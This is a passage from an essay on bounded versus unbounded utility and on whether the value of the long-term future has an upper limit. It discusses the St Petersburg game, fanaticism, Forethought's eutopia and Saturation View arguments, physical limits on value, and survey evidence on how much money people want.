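- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% is the same in both.
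- Continuity, or the Archimedean axiom: nothing is infinitely better than anything else, so a large enough chance of a better thing can always make up for the risk of a worse one.

Someone who meets all four conditions chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility, at least among gambles with finitely many outcomes. The zero and unit of her utility scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, but her preferences determine whether the scale has an upper bound. If it has none, then for any chance, however small, there is some prize good enough that she would give up the park for that chance of winning it.

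### The St Petersburg game

A casino flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on flip n, the player wins 2^n units of utility. The chance of that is 1/2^n, so each possible length of the game adds 1/2^n × 2^n = 1 to the expected utility. The game can last any number of flips, so the expected utility is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. The player should therefore prefer playing to any finite prize, although the player wins only 2 units in half of all games.

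If the prize is capped at 2^20 units, or about a million, the first twenty flips still add 1 each to the ticket's value. The game lasts longer with probability 1/2^20 and then pays 2^20, which adds 1 more, for a total of 21.

In the original version the prizes were money, and diminishing returns seemed to solve the problem, but they don't if the casino can offer big enough prizes and utility has no upper limit. For someone with logarithmic utility, a game that pays 2^n coins is worth the same as 4 coins for certain. If the game pays e^(2^n) coins instead, the logarithm of the prize is 2^n, and the expected utility is infinite. Prizes can be raised in the same way for any other unbounded utility function. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces this observation back at least to the mathematician Karl Menger, who concluded in 1934 that utility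 must be bounded. The economist Kenneth Arrow later defended the same conclusion in *Essays in the Theory of Risk-Bearing* (1971), which *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) cites as a leading statement of the view.

Infinite expected utility is odd but not in itself contradictory. Russell and Isaacs show how it leads to bad choices. In their example, Lin values every dollar equally and owns a ticket to a St Petersburg game that pays in dollars. A stranger offers her a ticket to a separate but identical game, plus $100, in exchange for hers. The round trip costs only $50, so she sets off. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she goes home without trading, $50 poorer. She would have turned back whatever the stranger's ticket had paid, even a trillion dollars, so she could have known from the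 start that she would be better off staying home.

Lin violates an infinite version of a standard principle. Under the ordinary version, if a question has finitely many possible answers and one option is at least as good as another whatever the answer, then it is at least as good overall. Russell and Isaacs extend this to questions with infinitely many answers. They argue that the usual reasons for the finite version, such as that a rational person wouldn't pay to avoid free information, support the infinite one just as well. The infinite version implies that no rational person regards each prospect in an endless series as at least twice as good as the last.

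This differs slightly from bounded utility. Russell and Isaacs keep completeness and transitivity, strengthen independence and drop the Archimedean axiom. So they allow a mother to consider her child's love infinitely better than any quantity of goods, as long as there isn't an endless series of things, each infinitely better than the last. The value she could gain from goods alone would still be limited.

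### A gamble better than itself

In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano derives a contradiction from even weaker assumptions, without assuming completeness, transitivity or even a utility function. Suppose a woman is considering an endless list of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before, so she would always swap a prize for a coin flip between the next prize and nothing. Suppose she is then offered a gamble that gives her nothing with probability 1/2, the first prize with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8, and so on.

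We can improve every possible result by replacing each prize with the coin flip she prefers to it, and "nothing" with a coin flip between nothing and the first prize. Her chance of the first prize is now half of 1/2, which is 1/4. Her chance of the second is half of 1/4, which is 1/8, and so on down the list. These are the same chances she started with, so she must prefer the original gamble to itself.

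Therefore, either her prizes can't keep doubling in value, or improving every result of a gamble doesn't always improve the gamble, or she can prefer A to B and B to A at once. Christiano calls giving up the endless list of prizes "by far the easiest way out". But he admits that the list only describes what someone prefers, and that it isn't clear people can reject their own preferences. He suggests that anyone who really has such preferences take the more drastic step of no longer using probabilities to represent uncertainty.

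A milder response is to limit the gambles the theory covers. The statistician Leonard Savage's classic axioms imply that utility is bounded. *Utility need not be bounded*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes this to a flaw in how the axioms handle infinite games and revises them to allow unbounded utility. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, had already extended the results of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern in a similar way. A person could then have unbounded utility as long as extremely good outcomes were unlikely enough. Christiano thinks a realistic person can't count on meeting that condition. If she thinks there is even a one-in-a-trillion chance that she will someday encounter a real St Petersburg game, then every option she has, even staying in bed, already has infinite expected utility.

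### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar difficulty without an infinite game. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Then he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and the chance of getting it by 0.999.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
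|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |

Each trade looks excellent, but someone who accepts all 10,000 will almost certainly die that night. (In the original story, the devil doesn't stop until 50,000.)

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has one of three unattractive implications. Reckless theories imply that, however good a sure thing is, an arbitrarily small chance of some larger prize is better. Timid theories imply that at some point a tiny drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize. Non-transitive theories imply that each ticket is better than the one before, but the final ticket isn't better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this third option aside.

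For anyone who maximizes expected utility, being timid is the same as having bounded utility. For example, a man whose utility from x extra years is x/(1+x) accepts the first three trades, which leave him with a 99.7% chance of a thousand years. He refuses the fourth, however many years it offers, because his utility from a thousand years is already within 0.1% of the maximum and the trade would take away 0.1% of his chance.

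This seems a sensible place to stop. But timidity has other consequences that are harder to accept.

### What the timid have to accept

The same man can be extremely cautious about ordinary coin flips. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, heads brings 10^10 years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. In the other gamble, heads brings 10^80 years and tails brings an hour and one second. If the value of 10^10 years is close enough to the upper bound, a timid person turns down the chance of a far longer life to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

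The philosopher Vann McGee, whom Russell and Isaacs quote, points out that bounded utility also requires a strange attitude to the future. If all future happiness can add only a limited amount of utility, there must be some date so distant that a person would trade a thousand years of bliss starting then for a Snickers bar today. Russell and Isaacs find that preference weird and say they don't entirely know what to make of such examples.

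Other problems arise when the ceiling applies to the value of the world rather than one person's life. If wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the world may already be close to its ceiling, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would then add almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas also describe a case in which a ceiling may fail to prevent people from betting on a long shot. They imagine a Utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that an earlier generation hid a horrible past. One policy would benefit everyone alive, but only if the past was good, as it almost certainly was. The other would benefit a few people, and only if the past was horrible. A timid theory may favour the second policy, because if the past was good the world is already about as good as it can get.

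Another way to resist the devil is to ignore very small probabilities, but then the value of a gamble drops abruptly at the cut-off. A chance of creating 10^80 lives that fell just below the cut-off would be no better than a chance of creating one life that fell just above it.

Recklessness also has unwelcome consequences. A reckless person who wants more years of life prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast but finite lifespan to a hundred years for certain. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on weak further assumptions, she must also prefer any chance of eternal life, however small, to any finite lifespan, so she could spend her life pursuing immortality on the basis of rumours.

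### In defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts recklessness about moral value, which he calls fanaticism. He imagines someone with $2,000 to give away, who can either buy bednets and certainly save one person from malaria, or fund speculative physics with a minuscule chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. He concludes that funding the physics is better, however small the chance, and that this remains true if the number of lives is finite but large enough.

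He knows that most people find this absurd, but replies that their instincts about small probabilities are poor. In studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on a fingerprint match with a 1-in-100 chance of being false as on one with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance, and some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% risk of catastrophic loss. These findings are a good reason to distrust the instinct, but they give no reason to think the opposite conclusion is true, so his case depends on what happens to people who reject fanaticism.

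One problem for bounded utility functions is that they can make a choice depend on past value that the choice can't affect. Suppose the utility of the world is x/(1+x), where x is all the value that has ever existed or will exist. A donor can add 1 unit for certain or take a 10% chance of adding 100. If the past contained no value, the certain unit is much better, with an expected utility of 0.5 against 0.099. If the past contained 1,000 units, the gamble is slightly better, at 0.99901 against 0.99900. The donor would therefore have to estimate how much value existed in the past, including in ancient Egypt, before choosing a charity.

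A theory can avoid this by holding that adding the same amount of past value to every outcome never changes a ranking. Wilkinson argues that someone who accepts that rule and rejects fanaticism faces a different problem, which he illustrates with the ancient Indus Valley. If she is uncertain in the right way about how much value that civilization contained, the risky option is at least as likely as the safe one to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some, so she must choose it. But she also knows that if she spent years researching the Indus Valley, she would stop thinking the risky option better, whatever she found.

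Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that fanatics can't consistently appeal to the general principle behind such arguments about remote events. According to this principle, if one gamble is better than another, it stays better when the same distant events are added to both. Let W be a St Petersburg game that pays in happy lives. Let X and Y each offer the same odds as W but one life fewer at every prize, so that W is clearly better than either. X and Y can still be arranged, using one extra coin, to pay as follows:

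| Extra coin, and flip on which the first heads comes | W | X | Y | W + W | X + Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heads, 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Heads, 3 | 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Tails, 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tails, 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Tails, 3 | 8 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

If distant lives make no difference, then W here and another W in a far galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But the last two columns are identical. Russell adapts this proof from Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*. They concluded instead that a coherent person who puts an infinite value on St Petersburg gambles can't be indifferent between all such gambles that offer the same prizes at the same odds.

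Russell says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and he shows that narrower versions of the principle can still support it. Wilkinson's examples therefore show that accepting a ceiling on moral value means giving up plausible principles, but fanatics have to give up principles that look just as plausible.

### What this shows about actual people

Much of Wilkinson's case doesn't apply to what people want for themselves. He accepts that someone's hundredth dollar or apple can be worth less than the first. It also doesn't seem absurd for a woman's existing wealth to affect which gambles she takes. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues against fanaticism on the grounds that people live only once, so a long shot is very unlikely to pay off within a lifetime. Wilkinson says this seems a good reason to reject fanaticism in decisions about one's own life, and he defends fanaticism only for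 moral decisions. So a ceiling is easier to defend for a woman who wants comfort and a long life than for one who wants to create as many happy people as possible.

But a theorem alone does not show that either woman's preferences are bounded. The arguments apply only to people who satisfy the axioms, and the jurors in Wilkinson's example show how far real judgments about probability can depart from them. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge*, responds to the devil's trades by arguing that people can sometimes violate decision theory without being irrational, since they managed without it for most of history. This is a reasonable response to a devil who offers 10^10,000 years, but it leaves people without a general rule for where to stop trading.

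Even for someone who satisfies every axiom, the argument shows only that utility has a ceiling, not how high it is. Suppose a woman starts with one unit of resources, and her utility rises linearly with her resources until they have doubled 110 times, then stays flat. Her preferences are bounded, and a St Petersburg game that pays in resources is worth 111 units to her. If her resources grew by a factor of 10^33, as computing capacity does in the estimates Restrepo cites, they would have doubled slightly fewer than 110 times, and she would still want the next unit as much as she wanted the first.

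## Whether the value of the whole future has an upper limit

### One solar system or twenty billion galaxies

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a future they call "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live on Earth and nearby worlds, all of them wonderfully happy. They do as they like as long as they harm nobody, choose among many cultures, and settle disputes without war. Nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. Most people would probably say this is about as good as the future could be.

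Total utilitarians disagree, because they think the value of a world is the sum of the well-being of everyone in it. On their view, having the same society in each of 20 billion galaxies would be 20 billion times better than having it in one. Humanity could reach at most about 20 billion galaxies without travelling faster than light, and these contain about 10^22 stars. If each star could support one such society, common-sense utopia would have one part in 10^22 of the value the future could have.

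Moorhouse and MacAskill compare futures using gambles, as in the previous section. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best future humanity could realistically reach a value of 1, so a future worth 0.5 is as good as a coin flip between the two. They call any future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great". On the total view, even a one-in-a-billion chance of filling every reachable star, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

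That is hard to accept. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) appeals to the intuition that no future is so good that we should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of it and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. Alone, this intuition implies only that common-sense utopia is worth at least 0.001 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best possible future is 1. But most people would presumably also refuse a coin flip between the best possible future and extinction, which would imply a value of at least 0.5.

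An axiology is a theory of which states of the world are better than others. Total utilitarianism is a linear axiology, in which doubling the resources doubles the value. The common-sense judgement seems to need a bounded axiology, in which the value of the world has an upper limit and one good solar system achieves most of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that very few bounded axiologies support that judgement.

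### What a linear view demands

On a linear view, a future can't be mostly great unless people use at least half of the reachable resources. A perfect society spread across the whole Milky Way would achieve only a 20-billionth of the possible value. People also have to use the resources well. A civilisation that used 80% of them at 60% of the best possible efficiency would achieve 48% of the possible value, just short of half.

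Moorhouse and MacAskill think real civilisations would miss by much more, because the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others. They cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky, who said something similar about the moments of bliss that came with his epilepsy. They also mention a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

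This evidence is thin, and *Beyond Existential Risk* is more cautious about it. People perceive light, sound and weight roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way, which would make extreme differences rarer. Forethought also argues that the best uses of resources should be compared with the uses future people are likely to choose, not with all possible uses. Almost every way of arranging matter fails to produce a working car, but that doesn't make General Motors likely to fail at making one. The paper is agnostic about how much better the best uses are than the likely ones.

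So the claim about efficiency may be wrong, but the claim about quantity rests only on arithmetic and is enough to make common-sense utopia nearly worthless by comparison.

A total utilitarian might have one way to avoid this problem. MacAskill (2025) points out in a note in *Better Futures* that someone who thinks infinite value may be possible could care mostly about the chance of producing some. People would try the most promising methods first, so extra resources would add less and less to that chance. But this doesn't help common-sense utopia, whose citizens aren't trying to produce infinite value.

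### A ceiling on the value of the universe

An alternative is to put an upper limit on the value of the universe as a whole. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that such a view would work almost exactly like a linear one, because the universe is so big. A curve that levels off looks straight over a short enough stretch, and everything humanity could ever do may cover only a very short stretch of the curve.

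Suppose the value of the universe is x/(1+x), where x is the total well-being it contains. The table shows how much value humanity adds to an otherwise empty universe, and to one that already contains 999 units of well-being.

| Units humanity adds | Value added, empty universe | Value added, 999 units elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0000010 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.0000099 |

Making a civilisation ten times as large makes it worth less than twice as much in the empty universe, but 9.9 times as much in the crowded one. The amounts in the last column are tiny, but this doesn't affect choices, which depend only on how the options compare. The same effect explains why the donor had to think about ancient Egypt before choosing a charity.

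The universe seems big enough for this to matter. Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, cite evidence that the whole universe is at least 154 times as large as the part humanity can reach. If life is spread evenly, more than 99% of it is out of reach. But nobody knows whether there is any life elsewhere, and the argument depends on there being a lot of it. Life in Earth's past isn't enough, because Tarsney and Thomas estimate that about 5 × 10^20 vertebrates may have lived so far, far fewer than the 10^33 people who could live at any one time if each of 10^22 stars supported a hundred billion. If humanity is alone, a ceiling on the value of the universe in practice limits how much value humanity can add.

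Tarsney and Thomas also show that a view can be almost linear without being close to total utilitarianism. They examine variable value views, which multiply people's average well-being by a factor that grows with the size of the population but eventually levels off. If the population is large enough, the factor has already levelled off, so only the average matters. If N beings elsewhere have an average well-being of c, then adding n people with well-being w changes the average by n(w − c)/(N + n). When N is huge, this is very nearly n(w − c)/N. Adding twice as many people then makes about twice the difference, as on a linear view, but adding people whose lives are worse than the average elsewhere makes the world worse, even if those people are happy.

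Suppose average welfare elsewhere in the universe is 50. Adding a trillion people at 60 makes the universe better, and adding two trillion makes it better by about twice as much. Adding a trillion people at 40 makes it worse, although each is glad to be alive. If most of the beings elsewhere are small, short-lived animals, the average is probably close to zero, and the view nearly agrees with total utilitarianism. If most belong to advanced alien civilisations, Tarsney and Thomas think the average could be almost anything. Someone who holds this view would need to know how well off the aliens are before she could say whether humanity should settle the galaxies.

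They illustrate the effect of a large background population with average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average well-being alone. A society of 10 billion people can either raise its own well-being from 1 to 1.5 or reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent 10^17 future people from living at level 2. If nobody else exists, an average utilitarian chooses the second option only if it cuts the risk by at least 25 percentage points. If there are 10^13 other beings whose average well-being is zero, a cut of about one in 8,000 is enough, and if there are 10^20, one in 40 million is enough. With a large background population, average utilitarianism therefore gives great weight to the number of people affected, although it seems at first to give that number none.

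### Ignoring what we can't affect

Tarsney and Thomas argue that treating distant aliens and dead animals as irrelevant to what we should do gives up the idea of making the world better, full stop, and can bring people with identical values into conflict.

In their example, two people, here called Anna and Ben, both want the highest average well-being, but each ignores anyone whose life is already over. Anna chooses first. She can create one person with well-being 0, who will be dead by the time Ben chooses, or one person at −1, who will live later. Ben then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Anna creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that life and creates the one person at 6, so the average from Anna's point of view is 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben has to count that life, and he now gets a higher average by creating three people at 5. The average from Anna's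 point of view is then 3.5, so she creates a life not worth living to influence Ben's choice. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5.

Theories of value that cap humanity's contribution and ignore everything else have a similar problem. Suppose the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 10 units of value, with equal probability. One option adds 10 units in either case, while the other adds 21 units if the rest contains 0 and 1 unit if it contains 10.

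| | Rest of universe: 0 | Rest of universe: 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total with the first option | 10 | 20 |
| Total with the second option | 21 | 11 |

The first option leaves the universe with 10 or 20 units at even odds, and the second leaves it with 11 or 21. The second is plainly better for the universe. But someone who values humanity's contribution x at x/(1+x) rates the first option at 0.91 and the second at 0.73, so she picks the first. MacAskill regards this as a major problem for such views. It seems more serious to someone whose whole aim is to make the universe better than to a bystander, and these axiologies are meant to describe that aim.

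### One bad star in 10^22

Suppose we accept that cost. Common-sense utopia can now be mostly great, as long as the ceiling is low enough for one solar system to get halfway there. Moorhouse and MacAskill's next objection concerns futures that contain bad things as well as good ones. There are two ways to combine them:

- **Separately:** apply the curve to the total amount of good, apply it again to the total amount of bad, and subtract the second result from the first.
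- **Jointly:** subtract the bad from the good, and then apply the curve once.

With the curve x/(1+x), 10 units of good and 1 unit of bad are worth 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 if we count them separately, and 9/10 = 0.9 if we count them jointly. Five units of good with no bad are worth 0.83 either way, so this second future is better than the first if we count separately, but worse if we count jointly.

One star's worth of common-sense utopia is worth 0.5, halfway to the ceiling. Suppose a civilisation fills all 10^22 stars, and all are wonderful except one, where people suffer as much as the others flourish. If we count good and bad separately, the good stars are worth almost exactly 1 and the bad star subtracts 0.5. The total is 0.5, the same as for a single good star, so one bad star in 10^22 has cancelled the benefit of all the expansion. A second would bring the total down to 0.33. On this view,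 a large future is mostly great only if it contains practically nothing bad.

The arithmetic is right, but the result may reflect the choice to count good and bad separately more than it reflects the future. Suppose common-sense utopia contains some suffering, a billionth as much bad as good. In one solar system that hardly matters, and the society is still worth about 0.5. If people build the same society around every reachable star, there is 10^13 times as much suffering. Good and bad are then both almost at their limits, and these near-perfect societies together are worth about 10^−13, barely better than extinction. Someone who finds this absurd has a reason to reject separate counting, and without separate counting the single bad star no longer matters much.

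The result also depends on where the ceiling is. Suppose it takes 10^20 stars of common-sense utopia, 1% of the total, to reach half of the best possible value. A civilisation that uses a tenth of the stars well and half a percent of them badly then reaches 58%, so it counts as mostly great by this fairly tolerant standard. But one happy solar system is then worth almost nothing, so this version gives up the common-sense judgement that made a ceiling attractive. It would also be a strange coincidence if the ceiling on moral value happened to fit the number of stars that humanity can reach.

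Counting jointly avoids the problem of the single bad star, but creates another, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale-tipping. A future with a million galaxies of misery, and just enough galaxies of happiness to balance them, is worth 0, the same as extinction. Adding one solar system of common-sense utopia raises its value to 0.5. It seems wrong that one solar system could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one while a million galaxies remain full of misery.

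Both methods also have trouble with how bad the future can get. Forethought asks us to imagine a hell that fills the solar system, and a machine that will either end it painlessly or make it ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, people should use the machine only if the painless ending is more than 90% likely. That seems reasonable, and it suggests that badness doesn't level off the way goodness is supposed to. But if goodness levels off after one solar system and badness never does, the worst future is about 10^22 times as bad as the best is good. This axiology would then favour extinction over survival if there were even a tiny chance of the worst future.

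Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that an axiology makes a mostly great future easy to reach only if it ignores the rest of the universe, has a low upper limit, and counts good and bad jointly. Hardly anyone would choose that combination for its own sake. But the linear view implies that a one-in-a-billion chance of a full universe is better than a certain utopia, which is at least as hard to believe as scale-tipping. The fact that only a few axiologies make utopia easy to reach doesn't show that they are wrong.

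### Dividing one's confidence

Someone who can't decide among these views might average them. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, a woman gives one-third credence to a linear view on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, and one-third to each of two bounded views on which it is worth 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so she should prefer a guarantee of common-sense utopia to any chance of the best future below about 53%.

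This compromise assumes that the best future is equally important on all three views. In the 1920s, astronomers learned that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought. If the linear view's best future always counts as 1, that discovery made any given amount of happiness count for less than a billionth of what it had before, so the linear view lost nearly all its influence on ordinary choices. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it absurd that a discovery about galaxies should have this effect. They think the more plausible ways of comparing the views give the linear one extra weight, because more is at stake if it is true. But then a person who thinks the linear view is probably false may still have to act largely as if it were true, a problem they don't claim to have solved.

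### A universe of identical bliss

On a linear view, the best future might also be extremely monotonous. If one kind of mind produces more well-being per unit of resources than any other, people should fill the universe with copies of it. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem in *The Saturation View* (Forethought, draft of April 2026), which grew out of work with Christian Tarsney.

Views that aren't linear face this problem too. MacAskill thinks a world of very different people who all have excellent lives is better than a world of the same size that contains only copies of the happiest of them. But two popular principles imply that it isn't. One is that a world improves if everyone in it becomes better off. The other is that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of well-being. If everyone in the varied world were raised to the level of its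 happiest member, that world would improve, by the first principle. It would then have as many people at each level as the world of copies, so by the second principle the two would be equally good. The world of copies must therefore be better than the original varied world.

MacAskill's alternative arranges all possible types of experience by similarity, like colours on a wheel. Each good experience adds "intensity" to its own place on the wheel and to nearby places, in proportion to how good it is. More intensity makes a place brighter, but each addition brightens it less than the one before, and no place can exceed a fixed maximum brightness. The value of the world is the total brightness from good experiences minus the total from bad ones.

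He illustrates this with a wheel of only nine types, arranged in a three-by-three grid. The eight outer squares are types of experience that can be very good or very bad, and the middle square is for experiences that are barely good or barely bad. An experience in an outer square spreads its well-being equally over that square and all the squares that touch it, including diagonally. Intensity x gives a brightness of x/(1+x).

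Suppose the world contains two "red" experiences with well-being 3 and 5, a "purple" one with 6 and a "turquoise" one with −4. Red is in the top left corner, purple is next to it in the middle of the top row, and turquoise is in another corner. Red's 8 units spread over four squares, 2 each, and purple's 6 units spread over six squares, 1 each. The table gives the intensity from good experiences in each square, followed by the brightness.

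| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 → 0.75 | 3 → 0.75 | 1 → 0.5 |
| Centre | 3 → 0.75 | 3 → 0.75 | 1 → 0.5 |
| Bottom | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The good experiences have a total brightness of 4. Turquoise spreads 4 units of suffering over four squares, 1 each, for a total negative value of 4 × 0.5 = 2. The world is worth 4 − 2 = 2.

A world with 80 units of well-being is worth more if the well-being is varied. If all of it is red, four squares get 20 units each and the world is worth 3.8. Adding more red experiences can never bring that value to 4. If the 80 units are divided equally among the eight outer types, the world is worth 8.0, and more well-being could bring it close to 9.

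MacAskill thinks that a second blissful life, identical to the first, adds almost as much value as the first. On this view, copies start to lose their value only when there are enormous numbers of them.

The grid also shows how MacAskill avoids the repugnant conclusion, which is that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than any number of people with wonderful lives. Barely good experiences light only the middle square, so together they can never be worth more than 1, however many there are. MacAskill says he can justify confining them to a small region because doing so gives the right answer. He also argues independently that some experiences, such as creative insight, don't come in barely pleasant forms.

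### How far away the ceiling is

The Saturation View puts an upper limit on the value of the world, because there is a limited range of different experiences to have. It therefore avoids the fanaticism that troubles unbounded views. It also gives a reason to stop accepting trades that each offer ten times as much happiness at a lower probability, since at some point the extra happiness can only come from near-copies of existing experiences, which add little value.

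But the ceiling may be very high. MacAskill's draft suggests that getting close to it would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. If a hundred billion people were alive at any one time for a billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10^18 lives. If each life lit one part in 10^24 of the wheel, together they would light at most a millionth of it.

This estimate changes greatly if we count experiences, as MacAskill prefers, because a century contains about three billion seconds. If every second of every life were a new type of experience, common-sense utopia could include every possible type. But people's experiences resemble one another, and nobody knows how to measure how much. MacAskill expects that a joyful and diverse future could still miss most of what is possible if all its inhabitants were broadly human, since it would leave out the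 experiences that alien or artificial minds might have. A person could therefore accept the Saturation View and still think that abundance for human beings would achieve very little of what matters.

### Objections to the Saturation View

In a follow-up post, *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill answers the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who objects that moving from the world of copies to the varied world makes particular people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake already accepts changes like that. He adds that most of us wouldn't want to spend a long life repeating our single best moment, even if we never got bored. Choosing a varied life makes some moments worse than they could have been, and we don't object on behalf of those moments.

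The first reply seems fair. The second is weaker, because someone who gives up a perfect moment for a more varied life also enjoys the variety, whereas when different people are involved, the one who loses out doesn't. MacAskill responds that the boundaries between people may not matter morally, and that we might all be living one life. Many utilitarians would agree, but people who think it wrong to sacrifice one person for a better overall pattern will not.

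Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, worried that if a billion people already have similar, moderately good lives, the view may favour giving any extra resources to one person, who can become a tycoon, because the world has no tycoons yet. MacAskill accepts that this can happen. But he says that making someone better off doesn't by itself create a new type of life, and that more inequality never makes the world better if variety stays the same. This answers a crude version of the objection, but in practice great wealth does change what a life is like, so the tycoon would probably count as something new.

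A reader's comment under the post argues that if the universe is infinite and sufficiently varied, every possible type of experience already exists infinitely many times. Each type then already contributes as much value as it can, and nothing we do can improve the world. The post doesn't answer this objection, but MacAskill discusses it in the draft and admits that we may well live in such a universe. He leans towards using numbers that include infinitely small quantities, so that one more happy life still adds an infinitely small amount of value.

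This restores the ranking, but it seems to bring the monoculture back. When a place already has infinite intensity, a second copy adds as much as the first, apart from an infinitely smaller difference. The curve becomes a straight line, as it did for other bounded views in a crowded universe. Humanity would then do best to make as many copies as possible of whichever type offered the most value per unit of resources.

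MacAskill thinks suffering is the most serious problem for the view. If the badness of suffering levels off as the value of happiness does, then adding a vast amount of some kind of agony to a world that already contains enough of it makes that world almost no worse. The addition could even be an improvement if it came with one barely happy life of a new type. If the badness of suffering doesn't level off, value has no lower limit, and tiny risks of enormous suffering can outweigh a nearly certain utopia. He prefers to let it level off, but only at astronomical quantities. He concedes that this doesn't remove the first problem in principle, but it confines the problem to worlds very unlike ours.

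### Limits set by physics

All this concerns whether value would level off if resources were unlimited, but they aren't. *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) argues that physics limits how much value people can attain, whichever theory of value is right. The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so people can never reach anything that is now more than about 14.5 billion light years away. They also have limited time, because matter will eventually decay and stars and black holes will disappear. And a cubic centimetre of space can hold at most about 10^66 bits of information. So people can choose among only finitely many possible histories, and one of those must be the best.

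They use the same facts to show that economic growth can't continue at close to its present rate. At 2% a year, the world economy would be 10^860 times its present size in 100,000 years. Suppose people turned the entire mass of the Milky Way into human beings, 4 × 10^40 of them, and each produced 10^100 dollars' worth of value every year. Reaching that output in 100,000 years would take growth of only 0.3% a year from today's economy. In the long run, the resources people can reach grow no faster than the cube of the time they have been travelling, and steady percentage growth always overtakes that. At Amodei's upper figure of 20% a year, an economy would multiply by 10^22, the number of reachable stars, in about 280 years, while a ship would need at least 60,000 years to reach the far side of our galaxy.

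Sandberg and Manheim argue that finite numbers can represent even the comparisons people describe as infinite, such as the view that no number of blueberries could be worth a human life. The Milky Way has enough mass for about 3 × 10^45 blueberries. If a blueberry is worth 1 and a life is worth slightly more than 3 × 10^45, a life is worth more than all the blueberries anyone could ever have, and both values are finite.

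Sandberg and Manheim's treatment of small probabilities is less convincing. A man who gives up one dollar for a 10^−100 chance of winning $100 billion must value the prize at about 10^100 times the dollar. They argue that such a probability is meaningless, because no evidence he could ever gather would persuade him that he had won. But he could spend the money even if he never believed he had won it. They also admit that current physics might be wrong. If that leaves any chance that people could create infinite value, the expected value is infinite too, and they can only give reasons for not letting that chance settle every decision.

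Even if their main argument is right, it doesn't support the idea that one happy solar system is nearly as good as the future could be. A finite list of possible futures has a best one, but the best may be vastly better than most of the others. A total utilitarian can accept all the physics and still think that common-sense utopia achieves only one part in 10^22 of the possible value.

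## Evidence on how much people want

Philosophers and economists argued about the limits of human wants for centuries without asking many people what they wanted, but psychologists and pollsters have since done so. Working hours give a rougher measure, because someone who wants nothing more that money can buy has less reason to work for pay.

### A lottery with equal odds

In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, the psychologists Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life, whether or not they could achieve it, and to say how much money they would want in it. They worried that people would name small sums because large ones suggest long hours, risky investments or crime. So, as Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, they asked each person to choose one of eight imaginary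 lotteries with the same chance of winning. The prizes rose in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion. The top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

Someone with unlimited wants should choose the $100 billion, but in every country only a minority did, ranging from 8% to 39%. In 86% of countries the majority chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia the majority chose $1 million or less.

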